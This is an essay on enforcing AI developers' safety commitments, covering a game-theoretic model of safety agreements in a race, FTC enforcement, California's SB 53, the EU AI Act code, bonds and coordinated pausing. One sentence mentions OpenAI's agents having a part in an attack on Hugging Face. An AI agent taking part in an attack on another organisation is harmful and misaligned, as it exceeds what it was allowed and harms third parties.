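*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing towards a large prize, B. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, s, but with probability pᵣ a disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. The developers also share a smaller benefit, b, in each round according to their speeds.

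Before the race, each developer can offer to sign an agreement to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. Each developer follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to sign? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Works safely if its rival signs and unsafely if not, but never punishes |
| PS | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that signs and then cheats |
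| AU-in | Yes | Signs and then works unsafely |
| AS-out | No | Always works safely |
| AU-out | No | Always works unsafely |

The simulation has 100 developers, who are more likely to copy another developer's strategy the higher its payoff has been. In the main simulations, B is 10,000, a race lasts 100 rounds on average, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5.

Without an agreement, the outcome depends mainly on speed (s) and risk (pᵣ). When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, two unsafe developers together earn s(1 − pᵣ) times as much per round as two safe ones. They therefore do better by taking risks if pᵣ is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent when s is 1.5. But developers copy unsafe behaviour whenever pᵣ is below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent. Between these two figures, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would be better off working safely, because a lone risk-taker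 usually beats a careful rival.

Punishment in the model slows the cheat down. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's falls by 0.3. Han and colleagues found that with an agreement available, PS became the most common strategy in the lower part of the dangerous middle range, and AS-out was the most common at higher risks. When risk was low, AU-out dominated and developers were free to move fast. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had signed, sometimes suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group. An outside institution that punished only signatories who cheated produced similar results to punishment by rivals.

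The agreement helps in the middle range because a developer using PS works unsafely if its rival refuses to sign, so the rival cannot profit by refusing. The developer therefore loses little against reckless rivals and gains the benefits of safety with any rival that signs and complies. When punishing hurt the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated.

The prize, B, does not appear in either threshold. A Windfall Clause that took half of B would change neither, as long as the rest of the prize still outweighed everything else. In this model, at least, developers take risks because speed wins the prize, and a prize that enormous would still be worth winning if it were halved.

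The model leaves out a lot. A disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but harms nobody else, so the claim that risky development is sometimes best for the group does not account for harm to the public. A punisher also has to see that its rival has cheated. The punishment in the model slows development, but a fine would hardly slow a developer with $200 billion in cash. A supplier that stopped delivering chips would come closer to that effect. The simulations support the idea of agreements that punish only those who sign, but they do not show how real companies would respond to one.

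### When the law enforces a published promise

A developer can sometimes rely on existing law for a penalty instead of designing its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking a promise, even one the law never required. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that this power could make the White House accord of September 2026 enforceable.

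The FTC's case against Facebook shows how this can work. In 2012 the company settled accusations that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and accepted an order to change its behaviour. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the penalty came only after Facebook violated the order.

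AI safety promises may be harder to enforce. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A false claim that a chatbot keeps conversations private clearly meets this test, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to pause training. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before it acts differently, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

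On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. An inquiry lets the FTC gather evidence and does not mean it has found a breach.

The FTC also belongs to the same federal government that punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. The Cato Institute warns that the White House accord does not define "robust" controls or limit the sanctions for breaking it, which leaves the executive wide discretion. Fear of an FTC with this much discretion might make a developer keep its safety promises, but it might also make the developer drop one that the president disliked.

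California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, enforces safety promises more directly. A developer with revenue above $500 million that trains the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois' SB 315 also concerns developers' public commitments.

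Under SB 53 the developer still decides how demanding its framework will be, and can weaken it if it explains why. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law makes breaches more visible and gives an outsider the power to declare them, but the fine alone would not deter a rich developer.

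The European Union's maximum fine grows with a developer's revenue, unlike a fixed bond or California's penalty. The EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. If developers of the most powerful models sign the code's safety chapter, they must write a safety framework, keep it up to date and report to the European AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue for the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $140 million based on its 2025 revenue, and about $2 billion based on a full year at its third-quarter rate.

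| Arrangement | Who holds the money or votes | What triggers it | Who decides | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit ownership | Directors who cannot take the profits | An attempt to pay profits to insiders | Courts and officials who oversee charities | Directors, within charity law |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, alongside founders with most of the other votes | No fixed event | The trustees | Several parties acting together |
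| Bond in escrow | An outside custodian | A breach defined in the contract | Whoever the contract names | Everyone who signed it |
| Windfall Clause | The developer, until it has to pay | Profits above a set level | Auditors and, in a dispute, a court | Everyone who signed it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A breach of its own framework, or a misleading statement | The attorney general and a court | Legislators, and the developer for its own framework |
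| EU code and AI Act | The developer | A breach of the AI Act | The European Commission, subject to the courts | EU institutions, and the developer for its own framework |

Of these, a bond could provide the clearest test of a developer's commitment, but only if its terms define a breach well and the developer agrees to put up enough money. The trust has more power over Anthropic than any bondholder would, but its trustees can choose not to use that power without breaking any rule.

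### Rules that bend and rivals that do not

A rule that nobody can change may hold a developer to a mistake. Suppose a company puts up $11 billion as a guarantee that it will not train a model above a certain size. It then discovers that a larger model would be easier to control, or that its smaller models are already dangerous for reasons unrelated to size. It would have to choose between losing the money and keeping a promise that no longer made anyone safer.

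The usual reply is that a rule can be hard to change but not impossible. Danish foundations can amend their charters if a public authority agrees. A developer's bond could let an independent panel free the company from its promise, or it could expire after three years unless the developer renews it. Sharma suggests that a company overriding a pause should record who made the decision and why before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead and explain later. He also proposes that boards test in advance whether the company could afford a 90-day delay. These measures allow exceptions but make them visible. They will not help much if the people who can grant exceptions always do.

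Anthropic raised a different objection when it dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if one developer holds back, a less careful one may take the lead. A larger bond would increase this risk by forcing a developer to keep its promise while its rivals caught up.

One answer is to make the promise conditional on what other developers do. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others should also pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The mildest version relies on public pressure. In others, developers sign an agreement, share an auditor who can order the pause, or face a legal duty to stop. If they sign binding contracts, a developer that keeps working could be liable to the others.

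Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think notifying developers through a third party, such as a shared auditor, might avoid some of the legal risk. A government could also grant an exemption, but the companies would then depend on that government to keep it in place.

Conditional promises also give the least careful developer a great deal of influence, because if every company will pause only when all the others do, one refusal releases everybody. The Cato Institute raises a similar worry about new companies that never signed the White House accord. A condition that required only most of the leading developers to sign would be harder to block. Someone would still have to check whether rivals were complying, and a developer looking for an excuse would be quick to suspect they weren't.

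Some promises don't need such a condition. A developer that publishes its test results, gives evaluators lasting access or reports accidents promptly loses little of its lead if rivals refuse to do the same, so it could back those promises with a bond without waiting for rivals. A long pause in training is different, because how much a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on whether others pause too.
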